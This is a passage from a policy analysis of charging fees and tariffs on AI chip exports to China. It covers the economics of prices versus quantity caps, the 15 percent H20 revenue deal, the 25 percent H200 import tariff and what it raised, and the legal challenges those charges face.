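Some proposals treat the harm as if it rose sharply at a particular ratio of American to Chinese computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants exports approved only while American data centres have at least ten times China's computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) suggests a target of around eight or nine to one and puts the current ratio between nine and twelve to one. Neither target is based on an estimate of how much more harm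 China could do at seven to one than at ten to one.

The sales under discussion are also large enough to make it doubtful that the harm from one more chip rises at a constant rate. Hwang (2026), in *The economics of compute export controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Without chip exports, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China, but unrestricted H200 sales could cut that to 1.2 times. The harm from each additional chip could easily rise slowly over part of that range and quickly over another.

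Nobody has measured the slope, because that would require several very uncertain estimates. The first is how much computing power China already has. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. An analyst would then have to estimate what additional chips do for Chinese AI, what better AI does for the Chinese armed forces, and how much this would change the outcome of a hypothetical war. Past export rules provide little evidence, since their most important effects may not appear for years.

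A government that doesn't know the slope has to decide which mistake would be worse. Weitzman thought that planners would then often prefer quantities, because a badly chosen price can lead to much larger errors. His argument matters less if the government can correct a charge quickly, and BIS's frequent changes to its chip rules suggest that it could. But raising the charge next year doesn't bring back chips already delivered. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rules tightened in 2023. For chips that stay useful this long, a cap on sales is a sensible precaution even if the government also uses a charge.

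### Whose gains count?

The invented case counted everyone's gains, including those of the Chinese buyers. An American official might count only gains to Americans, which can change the answer.

Nvidia has market power, meaning it can raise its price without losing all its customers. To sell more chips, it generally has to lower the price of the ones it would have sold anyway. With a straight-line demand curve, its profit from one more chip therefore falls twice as fast as the price buyers will pay. If only this profit counts, the marginal gain in the invented case becomes 30 − 4q, and c is 4 instead of 2. In the steep case b is also 4, so the cap loses its $0.9 billion advantage over the charge and the two do equally well, even though demand and harm haven't changed. The best cap falls from 500,000 chips to 375,000.

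Market power also affects how large the charge should be. If only American gains count, the charge should equal the security harm, because Nvidia already sets the price that earns the most from foreign buyers. If everyone's gains count, the charge should be lower than the harm, because Nvidia's high price already keeps sales below what they would be with competing sellers. Nvidia would probably absorb part of the charge. With straight-line demand and a constant cost per chip, a $10,000 charge would raise the price by $5,000.

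Nvidia's profit is an incomplete measure of American gains. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that chip sales increase competition for American companies that make AI models and applications. Any profit those companies lose should be subtracted from Nvidia's profit on the sale. A Fox News opinion article arguing for more exports puts the loss from the controls at $50 billion in annual sales, or $35 billion in profit at a 70 percent margin.

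That calculation assumes that chips not sold to China go unsold. If Nvidia's suppliers are working at full capacity, another customer will buy those chips. Suppose a Chinese company offers $35,000 for a chip and an American company offers $33,000. Selling to China then brings in only $2,000 more, before subtracting any security harm. The United States also ends up with one fewer chip, which CSIS says concerns some analysts of the H200 sales.

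Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, accept that losing the Chinese market may not reduce output while capacity is short. They argue that it still discourages investment in new factories and research, because companies invest more when they expect a larger market. This is a reasonable objection to counting only today's sales. They propose keeping strict controls and giving the affected companies tax credits, which would support research without sending more chips to China. If such credits work, lost research is a weak reason to set a low charge or a generous cap.

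### Two buyers and one price

Weitzman's model leaves out differences in harm between buyers, which take up much of a licensing officer's time. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to supply and two Chinese organisations want one each. A civilian company would pay $35,000 and do $5,000 of harm with the chip. A military laboratory would pay $60,000 and do $500,000 of harm. Selling to the company yields a net gain of $10,000, while selling to the laboratory causes a net loss of $460,000.

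| Policy | Who buys | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Charge below $15,000 | Both | Loss of $450,000 |
| Charge between $15,000 and $40,000 | Only the military laboratory | Loss of $460,000 |
| Charge above $40,000, or a ban | Neither | Zero |
| Screening, then a charge of $5,000 | Only the civilian company | Gain of $10,000 |

No uniform charge would exclude the laboratory without also excluding the harmless company. As the charge rises, the company stops buying first, and over a wide range of charges the only remaining buyer is the laboratory, which the policy was meant to stop. Auctioning a single permit would have the same result, since the laboratory would outbid the company. If the government has to treat both alike, a ban is the best it can do.

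According to *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, the best outcome generally requires taxing different people at different rates. Here, the government would have to charge the company $5,000 and the laboratory $500,000, which it could do only if it already knew which was which.

A uniform charge can also perform badly when the differences are less extreme. Knittel and Sandler (2018) found that even the best uniform petrol tax corrected less than a third of the economic loss from car pollution. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, showed that bans and other quantity controls can be the best policy when the harm a good does depends on who uses it.

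The example assumes that the most dangerous buyer is also the one willing to pay most. That is plausible for a weapons laboratory with a state budget, but a large internet company might outbid it. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a regulator who doesn't know how demand and harm are related and who judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. For a harmful good, this regulator's best policy is a ceiling on quantity. If the regulator knows whether buyers who will pay more do more or less harm, a uniform tax can be best.

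A charge becomes useful again once officials have screened buyers. With the laboratory refused, a $5,000 charge covers the harm done by the civilian company, and that company still buys. Another civilian company that would pay only $22,000 drops out, as it should, because the harm from its chip would exceed the $2,000 of value it creates. Weitzman's comparison between a charge and a cap also becomes more relevant among approved buyers, because those buyers differ less in the harm they would do.

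Wrongly approving the laboratory loses $460,000, while wrongly refusing the civilian company loses only $10,000. With these losses, officials should refuse any applicant that has more than about a 2 percent chance of being military. They would turn away many harmless buyers to keep out the few dangerous ones. Better information about buyers would reduce the number of harmless buyers refused, but a higher charge would not.

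*Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation* (2009) shows that when direct rules and taxes are combined, the best tax depends on how strict the rules are. In the two-buyer case, raising the charge to make up for dangerous buyers who slip through weak screening would only drive away civilian companies, because the laboratory would pay $12,000 as readily as $5,000. The charge should reflect the harm done by buyers who would respond to it.

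Screening achieves little if the civilian company's chip is then diverted to the laboratory. Trade in permits creates a related problem even when everyone obeys the rules. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model to permits and finds that fixed quantities may be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Chips in two approved data centres may not be perfect substitutes, for instance if only one of the centres has good security.

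### Trade taxes on goods with military uses

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, model trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In their basic model, two countries trade, and each has households and a defence department that buy goods. A country's welfare depends on its households' consumption and its military strength relative to the other country's.

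In the simplest version, the best export tax, as a share of the price that foreign buyers pay, is (1 + mS)/e. Here S is the share of sales that goes to the foreign military, m is the ratio of home to foreign military spending, and e is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the foreign military buys nothing, the tax is 1/e, the mark-up that a monopolist would charge. The remaining mS/e is a corrective charge for military use.

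A fuller example in the paper uses American chips. Roughly 20 cents of each dollar of chip exports to China ends up with the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents comes back to the United States inside electronics, which an export tax makes more expensive for Americans. The calculation treats military spending in the two countries as equal and sets e at 4, values chosen only for simplicity. Ignoring taxes on other goods, the best tax is 25 percent of the buyer's price with no military use, 30 percent with military use, and 27.5 percent with both military use and the returning electronics. If China could easily find other chips, so that e was 8, the tax would be about 14 percent.

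With these numbers, nearly all of the tax is the monopoly mark-up, and Nvidia already collects a mark-up through its own prices. The small corrective part would grow if military spending at home were far greater than abroad. Alekseev and Lin find that a government that can choose only between free trade and a ban will choose the ban if the best tax is high enough. A ban can therefore be consistent with their theory, but as a substitute for a tax that the government can't or won't use.

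Their tax has the same weakness as any uniform charge. The rate depends on the military's average share of purchases, so every Chinese buyer pays the same rate, whether it makes missiles or runs a shopping site. Their model also treats the chance of war as fixed. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) combines a trade model with negotiations meant to prevent armed conflict, so trade policy can affect the risk of war as well as its outcome. A chip tax that looks right when the chance of war is fixed could be too high or too low if the tax also changed that chance.

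Alekseev and Lin also simulated a US-China conflict, in which American export policy had a much larger effect when allies joined it and half the effect when goods were reshipped through third countries. Industrial policy that supported domestic production had about five times the impact of trade policy in the simulation.

### Does security have a price?

Some people object to this whole approach because they think governments shouldn't trade security for money. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned of the perception that national security can be "traded away for commercial gain" and wanted the government to say which controls were not negotiable. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, officials historically never treated export controls as bargaining chips.

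If the objection is that no economic gain can justify any loss of security, governments don't act as though they believe it, even in wartime. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* reports that Britain traded with its enemies in the First World War until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice, and that it began the war by restricting only a fifth of the goods it eventually kept from them. According to *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, from MIT's Security Studies Program, Britain let companies sell Germany cotton, jute and steel because it expected the war to end before Germany could turn them into military strength. Britain was wrong about this, so the case is evidence that governments estimate the harm from trade, but also a warning that their estimates can be wrong.

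Alekseev and Lin tried to infer how much the United States values security from its military spending. They estimated that it values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP, though the result is sensitive to assumptions about existing weapons stocks. With GDP at roughly $30 trillion, a shipment that lowered the chance of winning by one in 100,000 would do about $750 million of harm. Nobody can estimate a change in probability that small, so officials could not reliably set a fee per chip even if they agreed on the value of winning.

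The objection is stronger if it means that a payment doesn't make a dangerous sale safe. A corrective charge is meant to discourage sales that do more harm than good, and the money it raises is incidental. If the laboratory in the example pays the charge and gets its chip, the Treasury gets the money but the $500,000 of harm remains. A government that wants the revenue may also prefer a rate that keeps sales high over one that matches the harm. The 15 percent that Nvidia agreed to pay on some sales to China in 2025 was negotiated, and the President told reporters he had first asked for 20 percent. The Tax Policy Center listed raising revenue and restraining China among the deal's conflicting goals.

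## What happened when chip licences carried a charge?

The first charge on AI chip sales grew out of a dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with performance low enough to escape the export rules of the time. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for it anyway, along with AMD's equivalent, the MI308. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its quarterly filing. In August the government agreed to let the sales resume, and both companies agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue.

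### Fifteen percent of very little

Officials told Nvidia that they expected a share of its H20 revenue. In late August, Colette Kress, then the company's finance chief, said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). That left questions open, such as when the money was due and what would happen to a licence if Nvidia didn't pay.

Kress thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in the following quarter if political obstacles cleared. The government's 15 percent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. By the time Nvidia reported on that quarter, it had sold only about $50 million of H20s under the licences, which would put the government's share at about $7.5 million. A single customer outside China had bought about $650 million of H20s one quarter earlier, according to a call transcript from AlphaStreet, but the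 arrangement did not cover that sale. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, which would put the government's share at about $58 million. These sums are the most the government could have collected on the reported sales, and they don't establish that either company paid.

The Chinese government contributed heavily to Nvidia's poor sales. In 2025 it barred state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

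### How the charge became an import tariff

In December 2025, President Trump opened sales to China of the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20, and raised the government's share to 25 percent. On 14 January 2026 he signed a proclamation to collect that share as a tariff on imports into the United States. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out the terms, which depend on the licensing rule that took effect the next day.

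Nvidia's H200 chips are made in Taiwan, and the licensing rule requires those bound for China to pass through the United States first. Nvidia owes 25 percent of each chip's declared value on entry. The chip is then tested and leaves for China under its export licence. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, through a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff, since otherwise Nvidia could reclaim most of the charge once the chip left the country. Collecting the money at import also lets the government avoid openly taxing an export, which the US Constitution forbids.

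The tariff applies only to processors that fall within one of two narrow ranges:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory is too slow for the tariff to apply. The H20 is too weak to be covered, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful.

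Most H200s for American use are exempt as well. The exemptions cover data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres, and the Commerce Secretary may add others. The data-centre exemption applies only to sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. An importer supplying a smaller American site would have to qualify for another exemption or pay the tariff. Otherwise the tariff falls almost entirely on chips bound for other countries. For those chips, the 25 percent tariff replaces the general "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 rather than adding to them.

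The government's share of the Chinese sale price depends on the chip's declared customs value as well as the 25 percent rate. Customs valuation usually starts from the price paid for the goods when they were sold for export to the United States. Nvidia's products cost it about 25 cents per dollar of revenue. The duty on an H200 that sells for $30,000 would be $7,500 if the chip entered at its full selling price, but $1,875, or about 6 percent of the sale, if it entered at a declared cost of $7,500.

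Companies may also be able to avoid the tariff by using a foreign trade zone, an area inside the United States that counts as outside it for customs duties. The tariff applies when goods enter "for consumption", which in customs law means formal entry into the American market, and companies can hold and process goods in a zone before that point. Covered chips must enter the zone in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their treatment for any later entry into the market (EY, 2026). The proclamation doesn't expressly apply the tariff to chips that go from the zone straight to China, though the terms of the export licence might close this gap.

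### What did the government collect?

Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China under the new scheme in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts that quarter's shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 and the H20, below 1 percent of the company's $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, licensed Hopper sales to China reached $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

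| Licensed sales to China | Reported revenue | Rate | Most the charge could have raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, August to October 2025 | About $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million |
| AMD MI308, last quarter of 2025 | About $390 million | 15% | $58 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, quarter to 26 July 2026 | Below $890 million | 25% | Below $223 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

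On these figures the tariff raised at most about $820 million from Nvidia. The true amount could be as low as about $200 million if Nvidia declared its chips at a quarter of their selling price. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say how much of its Hopper revenue came from the H200, so some of that revenue may have come from chips that owe no tariff. The totals leave out any MI325X sales by AMD.

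A forecast attributed to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had put the government's revenue at $6.5 billion. At a 25 percent charge, raising that much would require $26 billion of sales, about eight times what Nvidia reported for the two quarters.

One report suggests that customs may have collected much more than Nvidia's sales imply. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia's reported Hopper sales would average about $5,500 per chip across that many chips, which is far too low. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 in mainland China, or about $37,500 per chip, including its share of the server.

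Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The difference matters because the tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, so Nvidia would have owed it even on chips that Beijing later kept out. If Nvidia had paid duty on all 600,000 chips at a declared value of $30,000 each, the government would have collected $4.5 billion. Nvidia's accounts can't settle the question, but receipts under the tariff's own customs heading, 9903.79.01, would.

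Whatever the total is, it may not grow much further. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. BIS had released its rule on remote access to chips the day before, and lawmakers from both parties were pressing the company over China's access to its products, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The rule, the pressure from lawmakers and the chips already waiting in Hong Kong could each have contributed to the decision.

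### Beijing's own quota

The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about the H200 within days of Trump's announcement and were ready to place large orders if Beijing agreed. They wanted it mainly for training AI models, where Chinese chips could not match it. Chinese officials called companies in to ask how many H200s they needed. The officials also considered a proposal to make buyers take a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

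Nvidia planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by the middle of February 2026 but missed that date. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running models for users. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tencent's chips were about 7 percent of the 150,000 BIS had approved for it.

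Beijing's limits reduced purchases without reducing demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers also turned to products that the limits and the tariff did not cover. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful and comply with the US export rules. If Nvidia delivers them all, they will bring in more than ten times as much as its licensed Hopper sales did in the two quarters.

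Many Chinese companies would probably have paid the full 25 percent charge and still wanted more H200s, but Beijing would not let the chips in. The number that reached them is therefore almost no evidence of how buyers respond to such a charge.

### Who bears a 25 percent charge?

The company that pays the charge does not necessarily bear the cost, because it may be able to raise its price. In a hypothetical market, a chip costs Nvidia $7,500 to supply. At its most profitable price of $30,000, Nvidia sells 225,000 chips a year, and it would have to cut the price by $1,000 to sell another 10,000. Its margin on the chip is 75 percent, the same as Nvidia reports for the whole company.

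Now the government takes 25 percent of each sale. Nvidia does best by raising its price by only $1,250, to $31,250, and selling 212,500 chips. The government receives about $7,810 per chip. Buyers pay $1,250 of that and Nvidia bears about $6,560, because it would lose too many profitable sales if it raised the price further. The charge takes a good deal of Nvidia's profit but cuts sales by less than 6 percent.

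A flat fee of $7,810 per chip would lead Nvidia to raise its price by about $3,900, and sales would fall by about 17 percent. Nvidia can't reduce a flat fee by charging less for the chip, so it would pass on more of the cost than it would with a percentage fee. A flat fee is therefore better for a government that wants fewer chips to leave, and a percentage is better for one that wants a share of Nvidia's profits with little effect on sales. The United States chose a percentage both times.

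If Beijing admits only 100,000 chips in this example, buyers would pay up to $42,500 for the last one. Sales stay at 100,000 whether the American charge is zero, 15 or 25 percent. If Nvidia's price is already $42,500, it has to bear the whole charge itself. If its price was lower, the companies with import permission were paying less than they were willing to, and Nvidia can recover the charge from them without losing a sale.

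### A rate without an estimate of harm

Neither rate was based on an estimate of the security harm done by each additional chip. The 15 percent rate came from bargaining. The January proclamation justifies the 25 percent tariff by American dependence on foreign factories, noting that the country fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Its findings do not mention China. They also justify the tariff poorly, because a chip re-exported to China does not make American data centres more dependent on Taiwan.

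A percentage of the price is also an odd way to charge for harm. If the price of an H200 fell from $30,000 to $20,000, a 25 percent charge would fall from $7,500 to $5,000, although the chip would be just as useful to a military laboratory. A corrective charge would more naturally be a fixed sum per unit of TPP, perhaps with a higher rate for riskier buyers.

The 25 percent in Alekseev and Lin's model gives the American rate no support, since that figure was for chips with no military use.

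The Commerce Secretary had to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that the President could decide whether to change the tariff. The review could have produced a rate based on security harm, but the proclamation asked for information about chips used in American data centres, not about how H200s are used in Chinese ones. The two charges therefore mostly tested whether the government could raise money from licensed sales, and they show little about whether a price can limit the harm.

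### Payment in investment

The United States has also asked for investment in return for chips. In May 2025 it agreed on a large AI data-centre project with the United Arab Emirates, which promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it would build at home. In October, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licences for Nvidia chips under the agreement once the Emirates had plans for matching investment.

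Requiring a buyer to invest as much in the United States as it spends on chips can cost the buyer much less than a 25 percent fee. Suppose an investment fund buys $1 billion of chips and must put another $1 billion into an American data centre. The fund still owns the data centre, so if the investment earns 7 percent a year and the fund could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, the condition costs it $10 million a year. A 25 percent fee would cost it $250 million at once. If the fund would have invested in the United States anyway, the condition costs it nothing, and officials have no reliable way of finding out whether it would have.

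An investment condition does, though, address one part of the security problem better than a cash charge. Some of the danger from chip exports depends on how much computing power other countries have compared with the United States. A matching data centre adds to American computing power, whereas tariff revenue does so only if the government spends it on that. This advantage is smaller while chips are scarce, because the American and Emirati data centres then compete for the same supply, and the investment may only move chips from one American owner to another.

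In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have tied large chip purchases to investment in the United States. The rule could have extended an arrangement with one government to many, on published terms. Buyers could have compared those terms, and Congress could have asked whether the required investment was too low. With case-by-case deals, it is hard to tell what a licence costs or whether similar countries pay the same price.

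### Is it wise to sell access?

Kessler argued that the H200 sales strengthen American technology companies. Supporters also had an argument from Jensen Huang, then running Nvidia, who said that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. On this view, the sales would be worth allowing even without the charge, which gives taxpayers a share of the gains. Kress made a broader claim about the H20 in August 2025, saying that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", according to Fortune (2025).

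This argument is strongest if Chinese developers come to rely on American chips and software. A manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud said in December 2025 that training leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia. But Beijing then let in H200s mainly for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and steered inference work to Chinese suppliers. The sales filled a gap in China's capabilities while Huawei and other Chinese companies kept much of their market. A supporter could reply that even 10,000 chips at each large company keep its engineers working with Nvidia's software. That benefit is modest, and the government has not made the estimates of harm needed to judge whether it outweighs better-trained Chinese models.

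Critics worry that if each approved chip brings in money, officials may find it harder to refuse licences. The sums so far are too small to affect the federal budget much. Even $600 million every quarter would be less than a thousandth of federal revenue, and BIS does not keep the money. The government also tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026, after the best quarter for licensed sales. The incentive could still matter to a president who wants a visible deal, because billions of dollars from a sale are easy to announce, while nobody can measure the loss of security. Larger sales would also strengthen the incentive.

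The effect on allies is harder to judge. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China. Those governments could reasonably ask why their companes should give up sales there when Nvidia can sell chips by paying a fee. A defender of the policy could answer that the H200 is an older chip and that allies license some older equipment too. China would have received at least as many chips under free licences, so the fee is not the main problem. But it does make the American case harder to argue, because allies have reason to doubt that a sale is dangerous when the government warning them about it takes a share of the proceeds.

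The H200 decision also raises a credibility problem. It followed trade negotiations with China, so Chinese officials have reason to think that further concessions might loosen other controls. They warned Washington against new chip restrictions in the week before the November rule. The charges did not make policy more predictable than private negotiation would have, although a published charge could in principle do so. The rate rose from 15 to 25 percent within about four months, and Nvidia's H200 shipments stopped within months of starting.

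That instability also weakens the administration's argument. Chinese companies have less reason to build their business around American chips if Washington may stop the supply, and Beijing has more reason to ration imports to keep them from doing so. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". His remark suggests that Chinese companies still value access to Nvidia's chips, but it also gives Beijing another reason to want them to manage without that access.

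## Can a government lawfully charge for an export licence?

American law restricts charges on exports in three ways. ECRA forbids fees for export licences, the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a separate clause forbids taxes on exports. Congress could repeal the fee ban or authorise a new tax by ordinary statute, but it has no power to tax exports. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the 15 percent or 25 percent charge, so the legality of both is still unsettled.

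### ECRA's ban on licence fees

Under section 4815(c) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, no "fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a licence or other authorisation. Congress made no exception for small fees or for fees that an agency other than BIS collects.

Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that both charges break this rule because a percentage of the revenue from licensed sales is a fee connected with the licence. She works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and wants companies and states to sue. President Trump's account of the H20 deal supports her argument. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, he said he had told Nvidia's Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something" in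 return for releasing the chip.

The government could answer that the 15 percent was a separate agreement. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. The government could also argue that the ban covers only fees connected with submitting, processing or considering an application, not payments on later sales. On that reading, BIS could not charge $50 for paperwork but the government could take thousands of dollars for each chip, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted. Thea Kendler, who ran licensing at BIS under President Biden, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals.

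The 25 percent charge is better protected from legal challenge, because Nvidia owes it to the customs service and BIS decides on the export licence separately. Dong calls this separation formal, because a company generally can't use the licensing route without bringing the chips through American customs.

She is right about how the scheme works, but a challenger would have to prove more than that. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions. According to Dong, a court could still step in if the agency had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. The fee ban is specific enough, but a judge would first have to accept that a customs duty is a licence fee. The ban is therefore a stronger basis for challenging the 15 percent deal than for challenging the tariff.

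### Who authorised the tax?

An agency may charge for a service if Congress allows it, but only Congress can raise general revenue. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished a fee from a tax by whether the charge pays for a specific service to the payer. BIS does no more work when the price of a chip rises, so a charge set as a percentage of sales looks much more like a tax than a fee. The tariff may have raised as much as $600 million in one quarter, which is more than BIS requested from Congress for its entire annual budget.

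In February 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the case against charges that Congress has not authorised. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* struck down tariffs that the President had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President regulate imports and exports in an emergency. Six of the nine justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. If it did, they reasoned, the statute would also allow taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The same reasoning should apply to ECRA, which lets the government license or prohibit exports but gives it no power to tax them.

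The judgment also helps the government defend the 25 percent charge, which the President imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets him "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court contrasted it with the emergency statute because Section 232 mentions duties and gives the President much wider discretion. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Court had already allowed the President to charge fees on licences to import oil under Section 232. The government can therefore cite a statute that permits tariffs of this kind, whereas it had no comparable statute for the 15 percent deal.

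Dong doubts that the H200 tariff adjusts imports, since it exempts almost all chips for American use, and most of the chips it does cover enter the United States only because the licensing rule requires it.

The government can reasonably reply that the tariff would encourage chipmaking in the United States. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that the White House said this. An H200 made in Arizona could go to China without owing import duty, so the tariff gives Nvidia a reason to move that production. The reason is weak, since few companies would build a factory for a chip two generations old. But courts have usually left such judgments to the President in Section 232 cases, as the federal appeals court for trade did when it upheld higher steel tariffs on Turkey in 2021.

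Trade judges have been stricter about other statutes. In May 2026 the Court of International Trade held that temporary global tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 were unlawful because the government had read the section too broadly (TaxProf Blog, *Trump's Latest Tariffs Hit With New Lawsuit By 25 States*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the ruling was on hold during the government's appeal. The states' lawsuit concerns the replacement tariffs, which the government imposed under Section 301 of the same act. Neither dispute settles whether Section 232 covers a chip imported only for re-export.

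### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates demanded it in 1787 because their states exported the most and they expected a northern majority in Congress to tax those exports. The Fifth Circuit's *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022) recounts that the delegates rejected a compromise that would have allowed export taxes for regulating trade but not for raising revenue. A corrective charge would therefore still be a tax on exports, even if Congress set the rate at exactly the security harm done by each chip and had no interest in the money.

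Courts allow a user fee, which pays for a service the government provides to the exporter, but they have kept this exception narrow in the main cases.

| Case | Charge | Result for exports |
|---|---|---|
| *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) | 25 cents, later 10 cents, for a stamp on each package of tobacco | Lawful fee |
| *United States v. IBM* (1996) | A tax on insurance premiums, applied to goods on their way abroad | Unconstitutional |
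| *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) | 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, for harbour maintenance | Unconstitutional |
| *Trafigura* (2022) | 8 or 9 cents per barrel of crude oil, for an oil-spill fund | Unconstitutional |

The Supreme Court upheld the tobacco stamp charge because the stamp cost the same however much tobacco was in the package, and because it exempted the package from the domestic tobacco tax. In *IBM*, the Court held that even a tax that applies equally to domestic goods cannot apply to goods in export transit. In *U.S. Shoe*, it unanimously rejected the harbour charge because the charge was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor guide to how much an exporter uses the harbour.

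A judge would therefore ask whether a charge rises with the quantity or value of the exports, and whether it fairly matches the government services the exporter uses. The 25 percent H200 tariff rises with the value of the chips and is hard to justify by the services exporters use. It can reach $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, while the harbour charge would have been $37.50. The cost of laboratory testing doesn't explain the difference, because independent laboratories do the testing and the tariff doesn't pay for it.

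*Trafigura* has less authority than the Supreme Court cases. Of the three judges, one agreed only with the result and another dissented, so no opinion had a majority. The Justice Department (2022) decided not to appeal but told Congress that it disagreed with parts of the ruling and would defend the oil tax in other circuits. Even without *Trafigura*, *U.S. Shoe* would probably be enough to defeat an open export charge of 25 percent.

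### Made in Taiwan, taxed in America

However, the charge is not openly a charge on exports, and the chips come from Taiwan. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, raised the chips' origin when discussing the 15 percent deal in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*. Nvidia could send H20s from Taiwan to China without their entering an American state. Such chips fall under US export controls, but they are not obviously "exported from any State". Dong concedes that some cases support this reading, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

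The administration gave up much of this defence when it brought the H200s through the United States. That detour made it possible to charge an import tariff, but it also meant that the chips would leave for China from an American state. The two charges therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| Objection | 15 percent of H20 revenue | 25 percent tariff on H200s |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA bans licence fees | Strong, because the payment was the price of the licence | Weaker, because the duty is separate from the application |
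| Congress did not authorise the tax | Strong, because no statute appears to allow it | Moderate, because Section 232 allows tariffs but may not fit this one |
| The Constitution bans export taxes | Uncertain, because the chips went from Taiwan | Strong, if a court looks past the word "tariff" |

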